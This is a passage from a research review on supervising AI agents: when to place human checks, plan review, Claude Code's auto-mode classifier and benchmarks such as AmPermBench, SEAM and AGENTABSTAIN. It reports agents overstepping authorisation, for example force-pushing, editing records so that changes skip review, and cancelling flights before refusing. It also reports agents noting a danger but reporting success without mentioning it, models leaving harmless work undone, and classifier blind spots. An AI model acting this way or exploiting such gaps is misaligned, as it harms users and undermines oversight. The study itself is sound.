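P is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j succeed, which is the product of their success probabilities. F(m) is the chance that step m is the first to fail, which is the product of the success probabilities of the steps between i and m, times the chance that step m fails. The sum covers every m from i + 1 to j. B[j] is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, which is the lowest T[j, k] over all possible next checks k. It is zero after the final check.

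The user always spends time on the check itself. If the work so far is right, only the rest of the task remains. If step m was the first to fail, the user inspects the steps up to m, explains the error, and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j. The calculation then continues from the state just before step m, because the repeated steps can fail too.

The software finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, which is always followed by a check. At each earlier step, it works out the best place for the next check, using the results it already has for later steps. This method, called dynamic programming, avoids comparing every possible schedule separately.

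### A five-step example

In Zhou and colleagues' example, the five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming takes one unit of time, as does diagnosing or redoing a single step. The example leaves out correction time, because the user has to correct every error no matter when the checks come.

If the user has verified step 4, the only remaining check is the one after step 5:

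T[4, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T[4, 5])

The check takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that step 5 has failed, in which case diagnosing and redoing it takes two more units. The user is then back in the same position, so T[4, 5] appears on both sides of the equation. Rearranging gives 0.85 × T[4, 5] = 1.3, so T[4, 5] is about 1.53.

From step 3, the user could check after step 4 or wait until step 5. The expected times are 3.06 and 2.39 units, so waiting is better. Continuing backwards gives the whole schedule:

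| Last verified point | Best next check | Expected time to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| Start | After step 2 | 7.51 |

Zhou and colleagues give the best next check as 2 from position 1, 3 from position 2, and 5 from position 3. These values match the table if "position" means the next step to run rather than the last step verified.

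When nothing goes wrong, the user checks only after steps 2 and 5. This schedule takes an average of 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. The check after step 2 is worthwhile because the first two steps have only a 49% chance of both succeeding.

### Testing the schedule with users

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing the cooking game *Overcooked* (16 steps). The simulation fixed how long the agent took and where it made its mistake. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

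With the model's checks, a task took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a reduction of 13.54%. Participants spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing and redoing. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because participants had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

The benefit depended heavily on where the mistake was. The extra checks cut total time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every trial in this comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and an intermediate check would only add time to those runs. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller than the 13.54% measured in these trials.

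More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the model checked almost every step when each had a success rate of 70% or less, but only the end result when the rate was 99%. A designer therefore needs the agent's current success rates, and may have to revise them with experience. Users' impressions are a poor substitute, since participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although real agents often failed at it.

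The exact positions of the checks may matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random. The best random schedule had about as many checks as the model's schedule and took only slightly longer. But within each simulated task, all steps were equally reliable. When some steps are much more error-prone than others, the model places more checks around them, and random placement would probably do worse.

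### When a step cannot be redone

The model minimises time and assumes the agent can fix every error by trying again, which is not true of irreversible actions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions consider factors other than time and include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

The five-step example can illustrate the difference such a check makes. Suppose the first four steps prepare a report and the fifth emails it to a client. If the agent sends the email after an undetected mistake in the first four steps, the user suffers an extra loss, L. The fastest schedule has no check between step 2 and the email, so it sends an average of 0.26 flawed reports per task. Always checking after step 4 prevents these if the user notices every mistake, but it raises the expected time from 7.51 to 7.95 units. The extra check is worthwhile if:

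0.26 × L > 0.44, or L > about 1.7 units

If a unit is half a minute and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, as in the earlier break-even example, the threshold is about 86 cents. Almost any flawed report sent to a client would cost more than that.

The threshold is low partly because this agent is very unreliable. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the time model would include only a check at the end. A check before the email would add 0.92 units and prevent about 0.04 flawed reports per task, so it would be worthwhile if L exceeded about 23 units, or $11. If users caught only 14% of mistakes at that check, close to the rate among Anthropic's testers, the threshold would rise to roughly $90. Many serious mistakes would still cost more than that, though a typing error in a routine update probably would not.

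If the fifth step of a task is emailing a report, checking the first four won't reveal a mistake in the email, such as the wrong recipient. The user therefore needs to see the finished report and the exact email before the agent sends it. A check after the agent sends it is too late to prevent any loss, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking the user at that point as notification rather than control.

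A check just before an irreversible action can also limit the damage when earlier safeguards fail. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, agents accepted false blame more often with a block on irreversible calls than with a written rule, but the block still prevented most of the damage.

CASEL, the system from Zhang and colleagues, assesses the consequences of an action before it runs, but it considers each action separately. A designer could combine the two approaches by first requiring a check before each action that would do serious, permanent harm, then using the timing model to place the other checks.

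### Reviewing the plan or the steps

The user can also review the agent's plan before any work begins. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes this review from step confirmation, which it recommends when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people do use the chance to review, but they may still miss problems in a plan they accept.

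In an experiment with 248 people, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared reviewing an agent's plan with reviewing its actions. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated service. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the plans were flawed from the start.

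The share of correct results in three of the tasks, and across all six, was:

| Task | No involvement | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange, flawed plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms, sound plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip, sound plan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Participants who could edit the plan could have split the step, although most didn't produce a correct result. Those who reviewed only the steps could change each action but couldn't add the missing one, and none of them succeeded.

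In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have seen this in the plan, because the agent hadn't chosen the itinerary yet. Reviewing the steps raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most participants still didn't end up with a correct trip.

Editing can also damage a good plan. On the alarm task, it lowered the plan's average quality rating from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and fewer participants got the right result. Being involved in planning also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. Across all six tasks, neither kind of review consistently improved the results.

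An agent with a sound plan can still easily make mistakes in carrying it out. Among 717 tasks with a high-quality plan, 235 ended with the wrong result. In nearly half of these, the agent chose the right actions but supplied at least one wrong input, such as a date or an amount. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the more general point that approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level input.

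Participants were also poor at recognising a bad plan. Depending on the task and group, only 3% to 27% correctly judged whether a flawed plan would work, compared with 75% to 97% for a sound plan. The simplest explanation is that people trusted nearly everything. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look convincing, and one participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

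A plan can omit an action or rest on a wrong assumption even when each step is sensible. Reading it more slowly may not reveal what is missing. Comparing the plan with the original request, item by item, would probably help, as would answering a question about its assumptions like the one Ghosh and colleagues tested.

The exact rates probably don't apply to current agents. GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind today's models, and the flaw in the currency plan came from a rule that each step could produce only one action. Participants also had little to lose in a simulation. But even with a better model, a user reviewing the plan can't check the itinerary or the payment form, because the agent hasn't picked one or filled in the other yet.

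### Plans that the user can change along the way

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started, even if a step revealed that the plan was wrong. Cocoa, a system for researchers (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), removes this restriction. It puts the agent's plan inside an ordinary document, where the user can edit the steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. The user can run one step at a time, correct its output, and change the rest of the plan before continuing.

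Suppose an agent first finds papers and then summarises them. If the search misses an important paper, the user can add it before the agent writes the summary. Several participants ran the steps one at a time because an error in the list of papers would have carried over into every later step. Others let the whole plan run and made corrections later, because they could read the early results while the agent kept working.

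In a study of 16 researchers, the median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with an ordinary chat interface. The two didn't differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful the researchers found the results. The study didn't measure whether Cocoa helped people catch more of the agent's mistakes. Because the comparison was with chat, it also can't show whether changing the plan along the way works better than reviewing it once at the start.

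In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that combines an editable plan with checks during the task. The user must accept the plan before the agent starts and can pause the work or take over the browser at any time. If the agent needs a new plan, it asks for approval again. It also asks before actions that the developer has marked as always irreversible, such as uploading a file. Actions marked as never irreversible, such as scrolling, run without a prompt. For those in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

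Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of human help by having a second language model play the user, with notes on how to solve each task. The agent's success rate on 162 research and reasoning tasks rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, but the simulated user also commented on its plans and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none. Unlike the simulated user, many real users wouldn't know how to solve the task.

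Twelve people also tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. They often edited the plan to add preferences the agent could not have guessed. They wanted approval prompts before payments and emails, but half saw no need for one before adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. Three also found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after they had asked for a change.

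## Automated checks in place of user approval

Magentic-UI uses a language model to decide whether some actions need the user's approval. Claude Code's auto mode goes further and uses a second model, called the classifier, to approve actions itself and block those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, but it has done much worse when the user's request was ambiguous.

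### How auto mode reviews an action

In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions the user's standing rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

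While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores standing rules that would let the agent run almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command. It still applies narrower rules, such as one that allows a particular test command.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer without written reasoning. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same information and reasons through it before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so few have to wait for the slower stage.

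In both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not sway the decision with a persuasive but wrong justification. In its tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at judging overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

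Without the results, the classifier in the earlier "cancel my job" example can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the restriction. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code then shows approval prompts again, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

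OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Most commands run freely inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach. A second agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

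### Error rates on real actions

For the March 2026 figures, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach:

| | False block rate | Share of overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes most of the false blocks but also lets more overreach through. With the quick filter alone, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would be answering prompts again. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit.

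*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the classifier's computing cost at less than one cent per check. In the earlier break-even example, where one action in a hundred is wrong, a check with these rates would pay for itself if a wrong action cost more than about $13, even if every false block lost $25 of value. The threshold for an approval prompt was $357.

The 17% is a rough estimate, however. It amounts to about nine of the 52 cases, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

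OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions in a test, but the cases were synthetic. It also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, the second figure shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions that users would approve, but it is weaker evidence that the reviewer's decisions were right.

### Treating a vague request as consent

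In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. A force-push may well be a way of cleaning up, but the user never mentioned it and may not want to lose the old history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

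According to the current documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch, the line of work that the agent would overwrite. An approval normally covers only one action. These rules should prevent some of the typical misses, but the documentation gives no new miss rate.

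Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. That suits a user who has walked away from the computer, but when a request is vague, the agent is more likely to guess what the user meant, and the classifier then has to evaluate the guess.

### A test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark that tests auto mode on this kind of request. Its 128 prompts ask an agent to delete old code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. In one, the user wants to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the queue also holds similar jobs that the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule determines which targets the user authorised. The prompts vary in how vague they are, how many targets they seem to cover, and whether they involve live systems.

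The agent attempted 253 changes, and more than half of them went beyond what the user had authorised:

| | Unauthorised changes allowed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits matter because the benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the record directly, and auto mode allowed the edit. Version control protects source code well, but it is less effective for a file that controls a live system, because restoring the file may not reverse what the system has already done.

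Even among the changes it reviewed, the classifier missed most of the unauthorised ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that it responds to how sweeping a command looks and doesn't check that each target is authorised, which would often require the results of the agent's searches. When prompts involved live systems, the classifier blocked a larger share of both good and bad actions. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

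With auto mode, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when it ran without checks. Each prompt ran only once in each mode, so the difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because the benchmark deliberately places forbidden targets next to very similar permitted ones. It leaves out ordinary programming work and doesn't measure how often real users make such confusing requests. All the tasks were simulated, and the agent was always Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the April 2026 test. For instance, it now receives information on whether a project contains unsaved changes before it evaluates a command that would discard them. The 81% is best read as a warning about vague clean-up jobs on shared systems.

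### Effects that a command does not reveal

Harmless-looking commands, like the setup script mentioned earlier, can mislead a classifier as well as a user. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of "make clean", which may delete only temporary files or may delete the source code and its history, depending on the project's build file.

The study used 102 pairs of tasks to measure the problem. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the tool also destroyed a file that the user hadn't mentioned. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmful tasks and 3.9% of the harmless ones, so it could not distinguish between them.

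The proposed alternative, Caper, combines an automated check with rollback. It takes a snapshot, runs the command with network access off, and gives a second model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. It blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones. When a model predicted the effects from the code without running it, the check blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, because the prediction left too much doubt.

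Wu and colleagues also ran 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. The share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. The software around the agent differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of both changes. The test also used other companies' models for the agent and the classifier, and 275 of the tasks involved planted instructions instead of ordinary mistakes.

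In a cleaner comparison, replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced harmful outcomes on SABER from 14.8% to 10.0%. Running and recording the command added about half a second when the model approved it. Caper can't help with an email or a payment, though, because a trial run would either do nothing useful or have the effect the user wanted to check first.

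### Harm and output in ordinary use

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is the closest evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents in daily work, which benchmarks can't measure. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a severity scale from 0 to 10, where 0 was a reversible change to a local file and 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

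Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. But auto mode sessions may run longer, giving more chances for something to go wrong, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit.

Another problem is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report the share it flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. A blocked attempt might also get a session flagged, which would add harmless sessions to auto mode's flagged total and lower its percentage.

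Similar caution applies to the figure of about 25% more pull requests among business customers who use auto mode. Fewer interruptions would plausibly increase the number, but keen users of coding agents may have already been more productive and also quicker to adopt the mode. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size, their quality or the work of reviewing the extra ones. Randomly assigning teams to use the mode would show how much of the increase it causes.

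Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But false blocks alone could explain that figure, since at a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing one.

### Whether users delegate more

A user who knows that a machine is checking may hand over more work, or riskier work, and watch it less closely. Auto mode is partly meant to allow this. Anthropic says the mode makes it more practical to leave models running for hours, and the self-driving company Nuro uses it for research agents that work overnight.

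The miss rate determines how much extra delegation would cancel the benefit. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, a user could delegate almost six times as many equally risky tasks before causing as much harm as with no check. At the 81% miss rate from AmPermBench, delegating 23% more tasks would be enough. Users who also moved to riskier tasks would reach that point sooner.

The usual reply is that many people had already given up on approval prompts: a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them off. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. These people were already delegating freely without a check, so even one that misses a fair amount is an improvement.

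The reply is weaker for users who did read their prompts, and auto mode is now their default too unless they choose otherwise. The documentation advises using it for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, but many people who get auto mode by default will never read that advice.

Anthropic introduced the default on Individual and Team plans in August 2026 and on other plans later, so it could measure the effect by comparing how the size and riskiness of people's tasks changed on each kind of plan during the gap.

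## Warning users that a task does not suit the agent

Checkpoints and rollbacks limit the damage after a user has handed over a task, whereas a warning could prevent the over-delegation itself. Suppose someone wants an agent to file a tax return that includes income from abroad. A general notice under the text box might state that AI can make mistakes. A task-specific warning, shown before the work starts, might state that the agent gets six in ten such returns right. If neither appears, the agent can still stop partway to ask which country the user lived in, or decline to file the return.

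A general notice is easy to add because it needs no information about the task. A task-specific warning needs an estimate of how often the agent succeeds at that kind of task. An agent that stops by itself has to detect, while working, that a fact is missing, that two facts conflict, or that it lacks permission.

### Estimating the chance of success

A developer could estimate the agent's success rate from past runs, but there may be few runs of the relevant kind. If an agent got 18 of 20 foreign-income returns right, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. Including ordinary returns would make the estimate more precise, but it might not apply to foreign income. Someone also has to check which past returns were correct, and a new model can make the record out of date.

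Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that current language models can't reliably estimate their own uncertainty. So although it would be simpler to ask the model how likely it is to succeed, its answer may not be reliable.

Users' own experience is a poor guide too, unless they find out when the AI was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with an AI assistant. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people more often (48%) than the always-right one (38%). Many delegated tasks also lack quick feedback, such as a tax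 return in which a wrong figure may go unnoticed for a year.

People also tend to react too little to the evidence they do get. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants changed their beliefs about the AI's accuracy about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Evidence that should lower an estimate from 80% to 60% would lower it only to about 70%. Participants who expected the AI to be right were more likely to delegate, so giving them an accurate estimate could improve their decisions if they believed it.

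Whether a task suits the agent depends partly on the worker, even when the estimate is perfect. In the earlier illustration from Huang and colleagues, delegating beat working alone only if the worker noticed enough of the AI's errors, so a warning that is right for one worker could be wrong for another.

### General notices and disclaimers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They answered each question on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right half the time on the logic questions. For one group, the advice ended with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. Another group saw highlights on the words where the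 model's uncertainty was highest, and a third had to work out the recommended answer from hints.

When the advice on a logic question differed from a participant's first answer, the participant switched to it this often:

| Form of advice | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
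| With hints only | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the balance between justified and unjustified reliance. The evidence for this is thin, because it was the only significant result among a dozen such comparisons (p = 0.04) and the groups' final accuracy didn't differ significantly. The other two measures made people follow wrong advice less often, but apparently they also made people follow right advice less often.

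The disclaimer may have had the same drawback on the jar questions. The share of people who almost completely adopted the advice fell from 32% to 21% when the advice was unhelpful, but also from 47% to 39% when it was helpful. The second drop could be due to chance. If it is real, and the advice is helpful 90% of the time, the disclaimer would make people reject about seven good pieces of advice for every bad one they avoid. A permanent notice on a reliable agent could therefore do more harm than good, unless the agent's rare mistakes matter much more than its successes.

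More detailed notices can lower trust without making people surer of when to rely on the AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The cards reduced trust by a little under half a standard deviation, and by more when they described risks specific to health. They did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. People who knew less about AI lost more trust, but they did not become more confident either.

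The cards also took more effort than the disclaimer, because each stayed on screen for at least five seconds and participants had to rate its importance. Some of the effect may therefore have come from making people stop and think. Nobody had to decide whether to hand over a real task. Lower trust could also lead people to avoid delegating suitable tasks as well as unsuitable ones.

A warning also doesn't give people the skill to find a mistake. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals an AI's explanations of its data analyses. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. In the first of two surveys, no flaw was caught by all ten participants, and each of them missed some of the flaws that could have led to bad decisions.

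Some of these flaws took no technical knowledge to notice. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey noticed. When Virk and Liu divided the explanation into clear steps, eight of nine noticed, but when they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did. Every participant received the warning, so the study can't show how much it helped. But participants missed many serious mistakes even with a prominent warning and money at stake.

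### Warnings about a particular task

No published trial appears to have tested whether warning people that a task does not suit an AI agent changes what they delegate to it. This is a serious gap, because such a warning is the safeguard most directly aimed at over-delegation.

People seem willing to give an agent more freedom on some tasks than on others. The 20 students in the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues gave the agent wide freedom on advice and low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. But they distinguished tasks by the consequences of a mistake, which a user can judge more easily than the agent's chance of making one.

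Studies of warnings during a task suggest that a warning's presentation and content affect whether users act on it. *MUSE* (2026) tested two interfaces that used the same method to detect likely mistakes in an agent's data analysis. Participants resolved an average of 2.8 warnings with one and 0.8 with the other. They most often acted on warnings with an obvious fix, such as one about testing a model on only a single split of the data, and more often left alone those that required knowledge of the subject. A warning before a handover might similarly work better if it offered an alternative, such as letting the agent prepare the tax return but having an accountant check the foreign income.

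False alarms could easily make a task-specific warning useless. Suppose 5% of the tasks people give an agent are unsuitable, and the software flags 80% of these along with 10% of suitable tasks. In 100 tasks, it would give four correct warnings and nine or ten false ones. About 70% of the warnings would be wrong, and users could learn to ignore them, as many did with browser warnings.

Researchers could test these warnings using an agent whose success rates they already know. They would give people a mix of suitable and unsuitable tasks, show warnings to a random half of the people, and record which tasks each group delegated. As with false blocks, they would have to count the suitable tasks that the warnings discouraged people from delegating, as well as the unsuitable ones.

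### Whether asking prevents overreach

By asking a question, an agent can correct a misunderstanding that nobody could have predicted before the task began. AuthorizationBench, in which Zhang and colleagues found overreach in 19.2% of runs, offers some evidence on how well this works. The benchmark contains 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. In one, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent publishes the user's code in a forum reply.

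Zhang and colleagues ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. A simulated user answered questions and refused any proposal that went beyond the original request. In 31.8% of runs, the agent consulted this user before finishing. Agents overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overreach were 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

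This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. An agent may be more likely to ask when the limits of its authority are obvious, and it might have stayed within those limits anyway. The adjustment for subject area doesn't remove such differences between individual tasks. Asking could still help directly, since the simulated user refused unauthorised proposals. To measure that effect, researchers would have to make agents ask in a random selection of runs and compare those runs with the rest.

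If asking caused the whole difference, making agents ask in the other 68% of runs would prevent about five cases of overreach per 100 tasks, or one for every 13 extra runs with a question. At 50 cents per answer, as in the earlier break-even example, preventing one case would cost about $6.60. That is worth paying to stop an agent from publishing private code, but not to stop it from archiving a few promotions. More reasoning did not replace the need to ask, since agents overreached in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

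### Recognising when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to stop and when to continue. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting information, so the agent should complete one and decline or ask for clarification in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets every pair wrong.

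Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, handled both tasks in a pair correctly 59.5% of the time. On average, the models responded correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for stopping. They were best at noticing that they lacked the necessary tools and worst at handling conflicting evidence. They were about as likely to stop when a task would make a lasting change as when it only asked for information.

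In 2.6% of the runs where it should have stopped, an agent acted first and refused afterwards. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The traveller would then be left without a flight. A user who reads that the agent has declined may also assume it did nothing. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent took no wrong action but never told the user there was a problem.

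Caution can prevent wrong actions but leave more useful tasks undone, as two models with nearly identical overall scores show. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and stopped correctly in 65.4% of those that called for stopping. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. If 5% of a user's tasks called for stopping, Opus would wrongly proceed with about 0.7 fewer tasks in every 100 than Gemini, but fail at about 13 more of the tasks it should complete. Opus would be the better choice only if the harm from a wrong action were at least about 20 times the benefit of completing a good task. This comparison overstates the effect of caution, because some of the failures on good tasks were not needless refusals.

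### Noticing a danger and going ahead

An agent may recognise a problem and still act. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office scenarios in which facts on different screens make an ordinary request harmful. In one, an agent has to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session uses a 40°C hot tub, and another shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

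General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. They almost always opened the necessary pages, so missing the facts was rarely the reason. With reasoning switched on, the models that the researchers examined had written down the conflict in about 50% to 87% of their harmful runs. They then usually confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the danger.

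*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) similarly found that agents that used a corrupted tool result warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers, although two models had mentioned the conflict in their reasoning in at least 88% of such runs with a code tool. A warning system that relied on the agent to report its doubts would miss most of these cases. A separate program could look for doubts in the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its actions.

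Stating the danger in the request prevented far more harmful actions than leaving the agent to discover it. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 51.9% of the harmful actions when the facts revealing the danger appeared only on screen, and 2.1% when the user also stated the conflict. A general instruction to check the screen for dangers reduced the rate only to 28.3% in a repeat of the test. A user who knows of a risk should therefore name it in the request, but many people delegate a task to avoid looking for such details.

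The Claude and GPT models in the study completed no more than 3.6% of the harmful actions, but most also left a lot of harmless work undone. Claude Opus 5.5 made none of the harmful bookings but stopped without completing 20.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-6.1-sol had the best balance at its lowest reasoning effort, completing 3.6% of the harmful actions and 83.6% of the harmless ones. At high effort, it completed only 24.2% of the harmless tasks, mostly because it ran out of steps.

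### When a record is ambiguous

Whether an agent stops also depends on what its tools show it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight when two reservations match that name. The agent shouldn't cancel either one without finding out which the user means.

When the search showed both matching records, such as two reservations, 36 earlier models acted without asking in 20% of runs. When it showed one record but reported two matches, they did so in 54%. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted without asking in either case. But when the search returned only the first match and didn't indicate that there was another, even these models went ahead in at least 93% of runs, because caution doesn't help an agent that has no way of knowing there is anything to ask about.

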